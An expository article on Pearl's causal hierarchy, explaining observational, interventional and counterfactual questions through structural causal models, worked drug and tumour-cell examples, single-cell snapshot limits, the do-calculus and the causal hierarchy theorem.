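# Pearl's causal hierarchy and counterfactual questions about biological mechanisms

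## The three rungs and the model behind them

Pearl's causal hierarchy, also known as the ladder of causation, is computer scientist Judea Pearl's classification of questions about cause and effect into three levels, or rungs. Rung 1 covers which things occur together in a system left undisturbed. Rung 2 covers what happens if someone intervenes to change something. Rung 3 covers what would have happened to the same individual had things been different. Data from a lower rung generally cannot settle a question on a higher one without added assumptions. Researchers can therefore use the hierarchy to check what kind of evidence a claim needs.

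Chemotherapy kills some tumour cells in a dish and spares others, even when the cells have the same or nearly the same genes. Cell biologists call this fractional killing, and Ballweg, Paek and Zhang (2017), in *A dynamical framework for complex fractional killing*, count it among the causes of drug resistance. TRAIL, a protein that triggers a cell's self-destruction, also kills only some cells. In experiments that also blocked the making of new proteins, some cells committed to dying 40 minutes after exposure and others only after 8 to 12 hours. According to *Fractional killing arises from cell-to-cell variability in overcoming a caspase activity threshold*, newborn sister cells die at much the same time, but after one or two further divisions their descendants' times of death are no more alike than those of cells picked at random. The similarity would fade this way if it came from ordinary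 fluctuations in the proteins that promote or block cell death, but not if it came from a stable genetic difference.

One can put three questions to such a dish.

Do cells with a certain marker, such as a high level of some protein, die more often than cells without it? This is a rung 1 question, and biologists answer it by observing cells. *Pre-existing cell states predict resistance to multiple treatments* took the five most resistant clones for each drug (a clone is a family of cells with one ancestor), traced them back to their relatives in the untreated population, and listed the genes that were already more active in those relatives. The experimenters added the drugs but did not set the activity of those genes, so the link between gene activity and survival is observational. Whether switching on one of the genes would make a cell resistant is a rung 2 question.

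The question of how many cells die if someone adds the drug is also on rung 2. An experimenter can answer it by adding the drug to some cells, withholding it from others, and counting the dead cells in each group.

Suppose a cell got the drug and died. Whether it would have lived without the drug is a rung 3 question, because it concerns that same cell under a condition it was never in. Counting more cells does not obviously help. Pearl points out in *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* that nobody can take subjects who have already had a drug and repeat the experiment on them without it.

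Readers often find rungs 2 and 3 harder to tell apart than rungs 1 and 2. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with an example borrowed from a textbook. Suppose someone offers 10,000 dollars for correctly calling a coin flip, and a player calls heads and loses. Before the flip, heads and tails have the same expected value, so the effect of the call on rung 2 is zero. But given that this player called heads and lost, tails would have won, so the effect on rung 3 is the full 10,000 dollars.

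### The structural causal model

One mathematical object gives all three kinds of question an exact meaning. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as a package of four things, $M = (U, V, F, P(U))$:

- $V$ is the set of variables that the model explains, such as whether a cell got the drug and whether it died.
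- $U$ is the set of background factors, meaning everything outside the model that makes one individual differ from another.
- $F$ is a set of functions, one for each variable in $V$. Each has the form $v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$, where $pa_i$ stands for the values of the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and $u_i$ for the background factors that bear on it.
- $P(U)$ is a probability distribution over the background factors. It fixes how common each kind of individual is.

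For the dish, the smallest useful model has two variables, the drug $X$ and death $Y$:

$$X \leftarrow f_X(U_X), \qquad Y \leftarrow f_Y(X, U_Y)$$

Here $U_Y$ covers the protein levels and whatever else decides how a given cell responds.

*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) uses a disease $x$ and a symptom $y$, related by $y = \beta x + u$, to show why the arrow in a causal model matters. The equation can be rearranged as $x = (y - u)/\beta$, which looks as if the symptom caused the disease. An arrow from $x$ to $y$ rules out that reading by specifying that the disease causes the symptom and not the reverse.

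Later sections rely mainly on two features of these models. First, if the causes form no loops, $u$ determines every variable, so all the randomness in the model comes from $P(U)$. This is a substantial assumption about a living cell, and some statisticians and philosophers dispute it. Second, the functions are autonomous, meaning that one can be changed while the others stay the same. This can fail too. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that alter a patient's behaviour, or how the outcome is reported, through routes the model leaves out. In that case, intervening on $X$ also changes $f_Y$.

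### Computing each rung

Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of an invented drug that looks very different at each of the three rungs. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. High blood pressure occurs in 95% of the resistant patients and in none of the others. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. Treated patients survive if they are resistant and die if they are not. Without treatment, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

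For rung 1, run the functions as they stand. Every $u$ produces some outcome $Y(u)$, and the probability of an outcome is the total probability of the $u$ that lead to it:

$$P(Y=y) = \sum_{u:\,Y(u)=y} P(u)$$

In the example, 29% of patients get the drug, and 21.5% get it and survive. Survival among the treated is therefore 0.215/0.29, or 74%, compared with 32% among the untreated, so the drug would look effective to anyone reading the hospital's records.

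For rung 2, delete the function that normally determines $X$, put a constant $x$ in its place, leave everything else alone (including $P(U)$), and run the model again. Pearl writes this operation $do(x)$. The value that $Y$ then takes for individual $u$ is $Y_x(u)$, and

$$P(Y=y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{u:\,Y_x(u)=y} P(u)$$

If everyone gets the drug, only the resistant 25% survive. If nobody does, survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40%. On average, the drug lowers survival by fifteen percentage points. The records were misleading because resistance raises both the chance of getting the drug (through blood pressure) and the chance of surviving.

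For rung 3, run two versions of the model on the same $u$. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, builds this into the definition: a counterfactual is the result of an intervention on a system whose random inputs keep the values they actually had. Both outcomes now belong to one individual, and one can ask how often each pair occurs:

$$P(Y_x=y,\; Y_{x'}=y') = \sum_{u:\,Y_x(u)=y,\;Y_{x'}(u)=y'} P(u)$$

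The patients who went untreated and died make up 48.3% of the population. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Pearl's book *Causality*, gives three steps for answering questions like whether the drug would have saved them: abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means updating $P(U)$ on what happened. Before any evidence, 25% of patients are resistant. But resistant patients seldom go untreated, and those who do mostly live, so only 2.2% of the untreated dead are resistant (0.0105 out of 0.483). Action means replacing the function for the drug by "treated". Prediction means running the altered model on the updated population. The resistant survive and the others die, so the drug would have saved 2.2% of the untreated patients who died. The same steps applied to untreated patients who lived show that about 89% of them would have died on the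 drug. So these doctors were choosing rather well, even though treating everyone would do great harm.

Calculating those last figures required the functions. With a full model, any question on any rung can be answered by calculation. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that in parts of physics and molecular biology, scientists may know the mechanisms well enough to do this. Usually, though, scientists have only data that the mechanisms produced, and it is much harder to determine whether those data fix the answer.

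### Two traditions

Pearl built this framework from earlier work. The geneticist Sewall Wright paired equations with arrow diagrams in 1921 to keep track of the direction of causation. In 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo treated an intervention as a change to an equation, and in 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold spoke of "wiping out" the equation for the variable that someone sets. Pearl says a slide in a 1991 lecture by the philosopher Peter Spirtes made the connection to graphs clear to him. The slide showed how a causal diagram changes when somebody manipulates a variable.

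The $do$ notation followed in the mid-1990s. The first edition of *Causality* (2000) described prediction, intervention and counterfactuals as a "natural hierarchy" ordered by the knowledge they require. Prediction requires only a joint probability distribution, intervention also requires a causal structure, and counterfactuals require some information about the functions or the background factors. *The Book of Why* (2018), which Pearl wrote with Dana Mackenzie, popularised the term "ladder of causation". Bareinboim and colleagues named the hierarchy the "Pearl Causal Hierarchy" in his honour. They also proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost all causal models, information from a lower rung does not determine the answers to all questions on a higher one.

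A separate tradition in statistics starts from the outcomes, without the equations. Jerzy Neyman introduced it for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it in 1974 to studies without randomisation. Each individual has one potential outcome for each treatment, $Y_1$ if treated and $Y_0$ if not. These are the same quantities as $Y_x(u)$ above, and Pearl took the notation from this school. Neyman and Rubin take these outcomes as given, whereas in a structural causal model the functions generate them.

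Only one potential outcome ever becomes visible for a given individual. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986, and it makes causal inference look like a problem of missing data, with at least half the entries gone. Two assumptions tie the visible half to the notation:

- Consistency: an individual who gets treatment $x$ shows the outcome $Y_x$. This presumes that "the drug" means one thing. If some cells get it in a solvent that is itself poisonous, there are two treatments under one name.
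- No interference: one individual's outcome does not depend on what others receive. Vaccines are the usual counterexample, since a person's risk of infection depends on who else has had the jab. Cells that release signals as they die would be another.

Potential outcomes also give a way to tell rungs 2 and 3 apart. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, put a quantity on rung 2 if it depends only on the separate distributions of the potential outcomes, as the average effect does. They put it on rung 3 if it depends on the joint distribution of potential outcomes, on some other combination of incompatible conditions, or on a single individual's outcomes.

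The effect of treatment on the treated is a borderline case. It compares how treated individuals fared with how they would have fared untreated. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists it on rung 3, since it refers to a condition those individuals were not in. Wu and Wang list it on rung 2, since it needs only two separate distributions within the treated group. They regard this as a difference of convention, and it is hard to see it as anything more, because in a randomised trial the quantity equals the average effect under either label.

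### Confounding, randomisation and the running example

In the hospital example, resistance affected both who got the drug and who survived. This is confounding, which means that the treatment and the outcome share a cause that produces part of the association between them. Pearl shows that a confounder cannot be defined statistically, as any variable associated with both treatment and outcome, because recognising one requires knowing or assuming something about what causes what. Suppose a drug kills cells by making them swell. Swelling is associated with both the drug and death, but it is how the drug kills the cells, so a researcher who corrected for it would remove the effect under study.

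Randomisation gets round the problem by changing the system. The experimenter removes the function that normally determines $X$ and puts a coin flip in its place. The coin has no connection with anything in $U_Y$, so the cells that get the drug and the cells that don't are alike, apart from chance, in how they would respond to either condition. It follows that

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = P(Y_1=1 \mid X=1) = P(Y_1=1)$$

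The first equality holds by consistency, and the second holds because the coin is independent of $Y_1$. The left side is an observable frequency, and the right side is a rung 2 quantity, $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$.

Now let an experimenter take a large population of cells and assign each one at random to drug ($X=1$) or no drug ($X=0$). Let $Y=1$ mean that the cell dies. Of the cells without the drug, 20% die. Of the cells with it, 60% die. Treat these percentages as exact, as if the experiment had used endlessly many cells, so that sampling error plays no part. Then

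$$P(Y_0=1) = 0.2, \qquad P(Y_1=1) = 0.6$$

and the drug raises the death rate by 40 percentage points. This settles the rung 2 question about the dish.

The question about the dead cell can also be stated as a probability. Among cells that got the drug and died, it is the share that would have lived without the drug. Pearl calls this the probability of necessity, $P(Y_0=0 \mid X=1, Y=1)$. The two percentages do not determine it, because they do not show whether the cells that would die without the drug are among those that die with it.

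"Leave it open" has an exact meaning, and Pearl defines it through the idea of identifiability. Let $Q$ be the quantity of interest, $A$ the assumptions, and $P$ the distribution of the data. Then $Q$ is identifiable from $P$ given $A$ if, for any two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ that satisfy $A$,

$$P(M_1) = P(M_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(M_1) = Q(M_2)$$

The answer to a causal question is identifiable if any two models that meet the assumptions and agree on the data also agree on the answer. To show that it is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that meet the assumptions and match the data exactly but give different answers. More data of the same kind cannot help, because identifiability is defined for a perfectly known distribution.

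Whether a quantity is identifiable depends on the assumptions and the kind of data, so a quantity that is not identifiable in one setting may be identifiable in another. The hospital's records alone would not determine the share of untreated dead whom the drug would have saved, but given the functions, division yields 2.2%. In the dish, the 60% death rate under the drug is identifiable, and the derivation used nothing about $f_Y$ beyond consistency and the coin flip. If there were no coin flip and the 60% were only the death rate among cells that happened to take up the drug, the second equality would no longer hold.

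## Why observation does not determine the effects of interventions

The hospital records in the example from Bareinboim and colleagues favour the drug, with 74% survival against 32%, yet survival would be 25% if everyone got it and 40% if nobody did. The factor that reverses the sign is the patients' natural resistance, which the hospital never recorded. Splitting the patients by resistance shows how:

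| | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 25% | 100% | 70% |
| Not resistant | 75% | 0% | 30% |

The drug adds 30 percentage points for resistant patients and subtracts 30 for the others. The others outnumber resistant patients three to one, so the drug does harm on average.

Doctors prescribe by blood pressure, and only resistant patients have high blood pressure, so resistant patients make up 74% of the treated (0.215 out of 0.29) but only 5% of the untreated (0.035 out of 0.71). Every resistant patient survives on the drug and every other patient dies on it, so the survival rate among the treated is also 74%. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive, so the survival rate among the untreated is 32% (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3). Comparing the two rates therefore mostly compares resistant people with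 non-resistant people.

### Two genes that rise together

Biologists meet the same difficulty whenever they measure genes in undisturbed cells. Suppose the levels of genes A and B have a correlation of 0.8 across thousands of cells. Put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At least three mechanisms would give this result:

- A drives B: $B = 0.8A + \text{noise}$.
- B drives A: $A = 0.8B + \text{noise}$.
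- A third gene C drives both: $A = \sqrt{0.8}\,C + \text{noise}$ and $B = \sqrt{0.8}\,C + \text{noise}$, with separate noise for each.

If the noise is normally distributed and of the right size, the three mechanisms produce exactly the same joint distribution of A and B. No statistical method can determine from these measurements which mechanism produced them, and neither can a neural network trained on an atlas of such measurements.

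Forcing A down to two standard deviations below its mean lowers the average level of B by 1.6 standard deviations if A drives B. Under the other two mechanisms, the average level of B does not change. Knocking down A therefore shows whether A drives B, and knocking down B in a separate experiment distinguishes the other two mechanisms.

Real genes often regulate each other in loops. Salehkaleybar (2026), in *One Intervention per Component is Enough*, studies a linear model of a noisy network at steady state, in which an intervention cuts one gene off from its regulators. Barring coincidental parameter values, the intervention shifts the averages of exactly those genes in the same feedback loop or downstream of it. If the gene had no regulators, nothing shifts. One intervention per loop is then enough to recover the strength of every connection up to a common factor, provided that all the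 other loops lie downstream of a single one and certain technical conditions hold. Salehkaleybar checks these conditions numerically but does not prove that they typically hold. The common factor remains unknown because a network that runs twice as fast has the same steady state.

Many explanations can fit real, limited data. *Practical indistinguishability in a gene regulatory network inference problem, a case study* (2025) compares 13,824 network structures for the genes that control which of two mouth forms a nematode worm develops. For each of three experiments, a set of models fit the data best. The sets shared some features, such as heavy involvement of the gene *nhr-40*, so a biologist could still learn something about the network without knowing which structure was right.

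### What independence patterns leave open

Different mechanisms can imply different patterns of statistical independence, so measuring a third variable sometimes helps, but not always. Bareinboim and colleagues compare two chains, X → Z → Y and Y → Z → X, in which every variable is on or off.

In the first chain, X is a fair coin flip, Z copies X with error rate $a$, and Y copies Z with error rate $b$. In the second, Y is the coin flip, Z copies Y with error rate $b$, and X copies Z with error rate $a$. Any given combination of X, Z and Y is equally frequent in the two chains. In both, X and Y are correlated, but not among cases with the same value of Z.

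Take $a = b = 0.1$. Then X and Y agree 82% of the time in either chain (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If an experimenter switches X on, Y is on in 82% of cases in the first chain. In the second chain, Y is on in 50% of cases, the same as without the intervention, because no causal path leads from X to Y.

Two causal diagrams are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. The fork X ← Z → Y is equivalent to the chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y. The diagram X → Z ← Y is not equivalent to these, because in it X and Y are independent overall and usually become correlated once Z is held fixed. Independence patterns can therefore determine the direction of some arrows but not others.

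Even that much requires the assumption, known as faithfulness, that independences in the data come from missing arrows and not from effects that happen to cancel. A second example from the same chapter shows what can go wrong without it. Two fair coins are flipped for each patient, and patients get a treatment when the coins match. Those whose first coin shows heads recover with or without treatment. The treatment would also cure anyone whose first coin shows tails and second shows heads, but these patients never get it because their coins don't match. In the records, treatment and recovery are independent, even though treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

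The causal hierarchy theorem has no exceptions at this step of the hierarchy. For any structural causal model, Bareinboim and colleagues build another that yields the same observational data but different effects of interventions. If the variables depend on each other, the new model replaces the arrows with one background factor that drives all of them. If the variables are independent, it adds a hidden dependence like the one in the coin example.

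### Snapshots of cells

Timing can also help identify the direction of causation. If A always rises before B, B's rise is unlikely to have caused A's. But single-cell RNA sequencing, the standard way to measure all of a cell's RNA, destroys the cell. Researchers therefore get only one measurement per cell, and they try to reconstruct how cells change over time from many cells at different stages.

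Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, worked out what such a crowd leaves undetermined. They treat each cell as a point in a space with one axis per gene. Let $c$ be the density of cells at a point, $v$ their average velocity there, and $R$ the net rate at which cells enter or leave the population by dividing, dying or migrating. Then

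$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = -\nabla \cdot (c\,v) + R\,c$$

In words, the change in the number of cells in any small region equals the net flow into it, plus the number that appear inside it, minus the number that vanish there. A snapshot gives $c$, but the researcher wants $v$, and four problems make it hard to infer $v$ from $c$.

The first is $R$. If cells enter at the left end of a continuum and leave at the right, they must be moving right. If the entry and exit points were swapped, the same density would imply movement to the left. Second, $v$ is only an average, so a slow, steady drift and a rapid back-and-forth with a slight bias give the same net flow. Third, cells may circulate in ways that leave the density unchanged, so a snapshot cannot distinguish a regular oscillation from random fluctuation. Fourth, two cells with identical RNA may differ in something that sequencing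 does not measure, such as how their DNA is packed, and may go on to different fates.

*Identifying Drift, Diffusion, and Causal Structure from Temporal Snapshots* (Guan, Janssen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the third problem. In two systems, all cells start at the same point in a plane whose axes are the expression levels of two genes. In the first system, the cells move at random and neither gene affects the other. In the second, the cells also circle the starting point, because one gene activates the other and is repressed by it. At every time $t$, the cells in both systems have the same round normal distribution, with variance $t$ in each direction.

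Weinreb and colleagues then asked which assumptions would give a unique answer. Their method, population balance analysis, assumes that a cell's measured state fixes the probabilities of its possible futures, and that cells move downhill on a fixed landscape, which excludes rotation. It also needs outside estimates of $R$ and of the amount of randomness. On a simulated population splitting into two cell types, with correct inputs, the predicted fates and timings correlated with the truth at 0.96 or higher. With fivefold errors in the inputs, the correlation for fates fell to as low as 0.77. On a simulated network whose decision depended on an oscillation, the method could not resolve the fates of the undecided cells at all.

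The paper also applied it to 3,803 blood-forming cells from mouse bone marrow and compared the predicted fates with laboratory tests of 12 cell populations from earlier papers. The correlation was 0.91, excluding one population where prediction and test disagreed. More recent studies supported the prediction for that population.

That is a good result, but it has an odd consequence, which the paper calls a paradox. A landscape of this kind can arise only if every influence of one gene on another is matched by an equal influence in return. Two genes that repress each other can meet this condition, but a negative feedback loop cannot, and cells have many such loops. A model can therefore forecast where undisturbed cells will go while being wrong about which genes control which, and a biologist needs to know that to predict the effect of a knockout.

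Later work has narrowed the problem by adding time points. Guan and colleagues assume linear dynamics, constant noise, and access to the whole distribution of cells at every moment. Two different systems can then produce the same distributions only if the starting distribution has a kind of rotational symmetry, and even then almost every system is identifiable. Sampling at intervals weakens the result, because a cloud of cells that has turned by some angle between two measurements may also have made an extra full turn. *Gradient-flow SDEs have unique transient population dynamics* (2025) covers nonlinear landscapes and needs only three different time points, as long as the population is still changing. But it still assumes that there is no rotation, which feedback loops may violate. *Ordered Diffusion Kernels* (2026) points out that without restrictions of this sort, even a continuous series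 of snapshots determines the flow only up to a circulating part.

Another approach is to infer how each cell was changing when it was destroyed for measurement. RNA velocity compares newly made RNA with RNA the cell has already processed, and estimates from the ratio whether a gene's level was rising or falling. Meng and Wang (2026), in *Decoding gene regulatory networks from single-cell RNA velocity*, prove that even perfect measurements may not determine the regulatory network. For example, if two regulators always rise and fall together in undisturbed cells, an effect attributed to one can be attributed to the other without changing the fit. For a linear model, perturbations determine the network if and only if the regulators' levels, taken over all the experiments, vary in every possible direction. Meng and Wang applied their method to perturbed human RPE1 cells, a line derived from the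 retina. The data met this condition, and the core of the inferred network was stable when they dropped some of the perturbations, but predictions on held-out data did not improve in every case.

Some of the difficulty is practical and may go away. *Live-cell omics with Raman spectroscopy* (Kamei and Wakamoto, 2025) describes Live-seq, which draws a tiny sample of fluid from a living cell and can sample the same cell more than once. Between 85% and 89% of the cells survive, though they temporarily lose 40% to 70% of their volume. Such data would resolve several of Weinreb's objections, but they would still be observational. Even if gene A always came on an hour before gene B, A might not affect B, because a third gene C could switch on both.

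### Climbing with a causal diagram

Observational data can sometimes yield the effect of an intervention, if one adds assumptions about what causes what. Researchers usually state these assumptions in a causal diagram, which has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the function for the second, and a dashed two-headed arrow where two variables share a hidden cause. The diagram leaves out the form of the functions, so it requires much less knowledge than a full model, but omitting an arrow is a strong claim that the direct effect or shared hidden cause does not exist.

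In the hospital, resistance affects blood pressure and survival, blood pressure affects who gets the drug, and the drug affects survival. Nobody recorded resistance, but suppose the hospital did record blood pressure, $Z$. Doctors look at nothing else, so among patients with the same blood pressure it is a matter of chance who gets the drug. Each blood pressure group is in effect a small randomised trial. The adjustment formula takes the survival rate in each group and weights it by the group's share of all patients:

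$$P(Y=1 \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(Y=1 \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of patients. In that group, 100% survive with the drug and 70% without. In the rest, 1.64% survive with it and 30.66% without. So

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(\text{drug})) = 0.2375 \times 1 + 0.7625 \times 0.0164 = 0.25$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(\text{no drug})) = 0.2375 \times 0.7 + 0.7625 \times 0.3066 = 0.40$$

These are the true effects, recovered from the same records that made the drug look good, and without anyone measuring resistance.

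By Pearl's back-door criterion, this adjustment works if the variables adjusted for are not effects of the treatment and they block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Here the only such path runs from the drug back to blood pressure, then to resistance, then to survival, and adjusting for blood pressure blocks it.

The formula is a special case of the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain $do$. When the diagram meets certain conditions, the rules let one drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome, replace an intervention with an observation, or drop an intervention that has no effect on the outcome. In the hospital example, the derivation splits patients by blood pressure and then takes two steps. The drug does not change blood pressure, so $P(z \mid do(x))$ becomes $P(z)$.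 Within a blood pressure group, nothing confounds the drug's effect, so $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ becomes $P(y \mid x, z)$, and the resulting expression no longer contains $do$.

The rules also solve cases where adjusting for the confounder is impossible. Suppose a hidden factor affects both treatment and survival, but the drug works entirely through the level of a recorded protein, which the hidden factor does not directly affect. One can then estimate the drug's effect on the protein from the records, and the protein's effect on survival by adjusting for the drug. Combining the two gives the drug's effect on survival. This method is called front-door adjustment.

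The do-calculus is complete, which means that if no sequence of its steps removes the $do$, the diagram and the data do not determine the effect. The simplest such case is a treatment that may affect the outcome while a hidden factor affects both. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models that share this diagram and produce identical data. In both, a hidden coin decides who takes the treatment, and a quarter of those who take it have the outcome. If everyone took it, the outcome would occur in 5/8 of people in one model and 1/4 in the other. The models differ in how the people who avoid the treatment would respond to it, and the data include no such person taking it.

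An incorrect diagram is more dangerous, because the formula still returns a number. The hospital calculation is valid only if nothing except blood pressure influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. Bareinboim and colleagues build a rival model in which the other influences on the doctors also affect survival, and the drug does nothing. This model reproduces the hospital's records exactly, including the survival rates within each blood pressure group. Adjustment would again give 25% and 40%, but survival would really be 44% whether everyone got the drug or nobody did. The records therefore cannot show which model is correct. A randomised trial could, because survival in its two arms would differ by 15 percentage points under the first model and not at all under the second.

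## Why experiments do not determine counterfactuals

A randomised trial would show what the hospital's drug does on average, which the records alone could not. In the dish of tumour cells, 20% die without the drug and 60% die with it. But even a perfect trial leaves some questions open, such as whether a cell that died with the drug would have lived without it.

### Three populations behind one trial

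In a structural causal model, every cell has a definite outcome with the drug and a definite outcome without it. A cell may therefore die either way, die only with the drug, die only without it, or survive either way. A cell might die only without the drug if, for instance, the drug stops cells from dividing and the cell would otherwise have died while dividing.

Many mixtures of these cells would produce the trial's results. Here are three of them:

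| | Nested | Independent | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die either way | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| Die only with the drug | 40% | 48% | 60% |
| Die only without the drug | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| Survive either way | 40% | 32% | 20% |
| Total deaths with the drug | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total deaths without the drug | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of necessity | 2/3 | 0.8 | 1 |

In the nested population, the drug kills 40% of cells, and another 20% die with or without it. In the opposed population, the drug saves every cell that would have died without it and kills three quarters of the rest. In the independent population, a cell's outcome without the drug is independent of its outcome with the drug, so 12% of cells (0.2 × 0.6) die either way.

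The probability of necessity is the share of deaths under the drug that would not have happened without it. It is 40 out of 60 in the nested population, 48 out of 60 in the independent one, and 60 out of 60 in the opposed one.

A larger trial would not distinguish the three populations, which differ only in how the two outcomes pair up within a cell. Each cell enters one arm and shows one outcome, so the trial never measures both outcomes in the same cell. Suppose an experimenter treats 1,000 cells, leaves another 1,000 untreated, and counts 597 deaths among the treated and 204 among the untreated. These counts are equally probable in all three populations, because in each one a treated cell dies with probability 0.6 and an untreated cell with probability 0.2. Testing a million cells would only make the estimates of these two probabilities more precise.

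Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) does this for the simplest causal model, in which a cause with two values affects an outcome with two values. The outcome can respond to the cause in four ways, which correspond to the four kinds of cell. Their shares add up to 100%, so there are three unknown numbers. The trial supplies two, which leaves one free. Call it $a$, the share of cells that die either way. The other shares follow from it:

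$$\text{only with the drug} = 0.6 - a, \quad \text{only without} = 0.2 - a, \quad \text{survive} = 0.2 + a$$

The probability of necessity is $(0.6 - a)/0.6$. No share can be negative, so $a$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The nested and opposed populations are the two extremes.

The gap widens quickly with more conditions. If an experimenter tests cells under ten conditions, one per cell, each cell has ten potential outcomes, which can combine in 1,024 ways. The experiment yields ten death rates, but describing the population would take 1,023 numbers.

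The trial does determine that the share of cells the drug kills exceeds the share it saves by 40 percentage points. Wu and Wang use two groups of patients to show why the separate shares can matter. In both groups, 40% of patients survive without treatment and 60% survive with it. In one group, the treatment saves 20% of patients and harms nobody. In the other, it saves 50% and kills 30%. The average effect is the same, but a doctor who puts great weight on not killing patients might treat only the first group.

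### Two models that disagree completely

In the dish, the probability of necessity must be at least two thirds. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example, based on an earlier one by Pearl, in which the data do not narrow the answer at all.

In each of two models, two fair coins are flipped for every patient. The first coin decides whether the patient gets a treatment, and the second affects recovery. In the inert model, patients recover if the second coin shows heads, whether or not they got the treatment. In the reversing model, treated patients recover if the second coin shows heads, and untreated patients recover if it shows tails.

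| Second coin | Inert model, treated | Inert model, untreated | Reversing model, treated | Reversing model, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | recovers | recovers | recovers | dies |
| Tails | dies | dies | dies | recovers |

Under both models, a quarter of the patients in the records are treated and recover, a quarter are treated and die, and the untreated half splits the same way. A randomised trial also gives the same result under both, with half of each arm recovering.

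If a patient got the treatment and died, their second coin must have shown tails. The probability that they would have lived without the treatment is then 0 in the inert model and 1 in the reversing model.

In the reversing model, the treatment saves half of the patients and kills the other half, but anyone who saw the trial results would probably conclude that it does nothing.

A causal diagram often lets us answer rung 2 questions with rung 1 data, but it doesn't help much in answering rung 3 questions with rung 2 data. A diagram with an arrow from treatment to recovery allows both models, because it does not specify the form of the function. The three populations in the dish also share one diagram, with an arrow from the drug to death. A diagram would help only if the scientist knew enough to leave the arrow out, which would exclude the reversing model.

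### The causal hierarchy theorem

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, such examples are typical. For almost every structural causal model, at least one counterfactual question cannot be answered even from the results of every possible experiment.

The precise statement rests on the idea of collapse. Let $M^*$ be the true model, and let $L_i(M)$ stand for all the answers that a model $M$ yields on rung $i$. Rung 3 collapses to rung 2 relative to $M^*$ if, for every model $M$ with the same variables,

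$$L_2(M) = L_2(M^*) \;\Rightarrow\; L_3(M) = L_3(M^*)$$

If experiments determined counterfactuals, a scientist could use any model that matched all the experiments to calculate the correct answer to every counterfactual question, even if the model's mechanisms were wrong.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the models in which any rung collapses to a lower one have measure zero. They count two models as the same if they agree on all of rung 3, so each distinct model corresponds to a list of probabilities, and so to a point in a space with one axis per probability. The possible points fill a convex region, and the measure of a set of models is its ordinary volume (Lebesgue measure) within that region. If a model were drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the region, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be 0.

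In the dish example, a coin flip decides which cells get the drug, so models differ only in their shares of the four kinds of cell. The space of models is a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Each point is a possible mixture, and each corner is a population made up of one kind of cell. The mixtures that produce a given trial result lie on a straight line through the tetrahedron, and the three populations in the table above all lie on one such line.

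The hierarchy collapses where the line touches the tetrahedron at only one point, so that only one mixture fits. This happens only if one of the two death rates is exactly 0% or 100%. Such mixtures make up four of the tetrahedron's six edges. Edges have no volume, so a point picked at random has zero probability of lying on one.

Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of computing power can close the gap.

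### How the proof works

The proof for rungs 2 and 3 starts from any typical model and changes it slightly so that every experiment gives the same result but some joint probability differs.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, illustrate the idea with a population in which half the individuals have an outcome whether or not they are treated and half never have it. They then change a small share $\varepsilon$ of the population from each half, so that those from one half have the outcome only with treatment and those from the other have it only without treatment. The overall rate under each condition stays at 50%, but the share of individuals whose outcome depends on treatment rises from zero to $2\varepsilon$.

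The same change turns the nested population in the dish into the independent one. It moves 8% of all cells from the group that dies either way to the group that dies only without the drug, and another 8% from the group that survives either way to the group that dies only with it. The first move lowers the death rate with the drug by 8 percentage points and the second raises it by 8, so it stays the same. Neither move affects the death rate without the drug. Moving 20% instead of 8% each time gives the opposed population.

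With more than two variables, the change has to leave many more experiments alone, because an experimenter can set any of the variables, alone or together. The general proof by Ibeling and Icard handles this as follows:

1. Choose a cause $X$ that comes before all the other variables, such as the drug, and a later outcome $Y$. Look only at individuals who would not get the drug if nobody intervened.
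2. Among them, find two groups that respond in opposite ways, such as cells that die either way and cells that survive either way. If these do not both exist, cells that the drug kills and cells that it saves will do.
3. Match a small share of one group with an equally large share of the other.
4. Change the mechanisms so that, if someone gives these individuals the drug, matched partners swap roles. Each then behaves, in every later variable, as its partner would have behaved.

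If an experiment gives every cell the drug, the mixture of behaviours is the same as before, because partners have only exchanged how they behave with the drug. If an experiment withholds the drug, the results are also the same, because the exchange does not affect how cells behave without it. But a cell that used to die either way now dies without the drug and survives with it, so the joint distribution of the two outcomes is different.

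The argument requires only that, among individuals who would not naturally get the drug, both outcomes occur with the drug and both occur without it. Otherwise, step 2 may fail.

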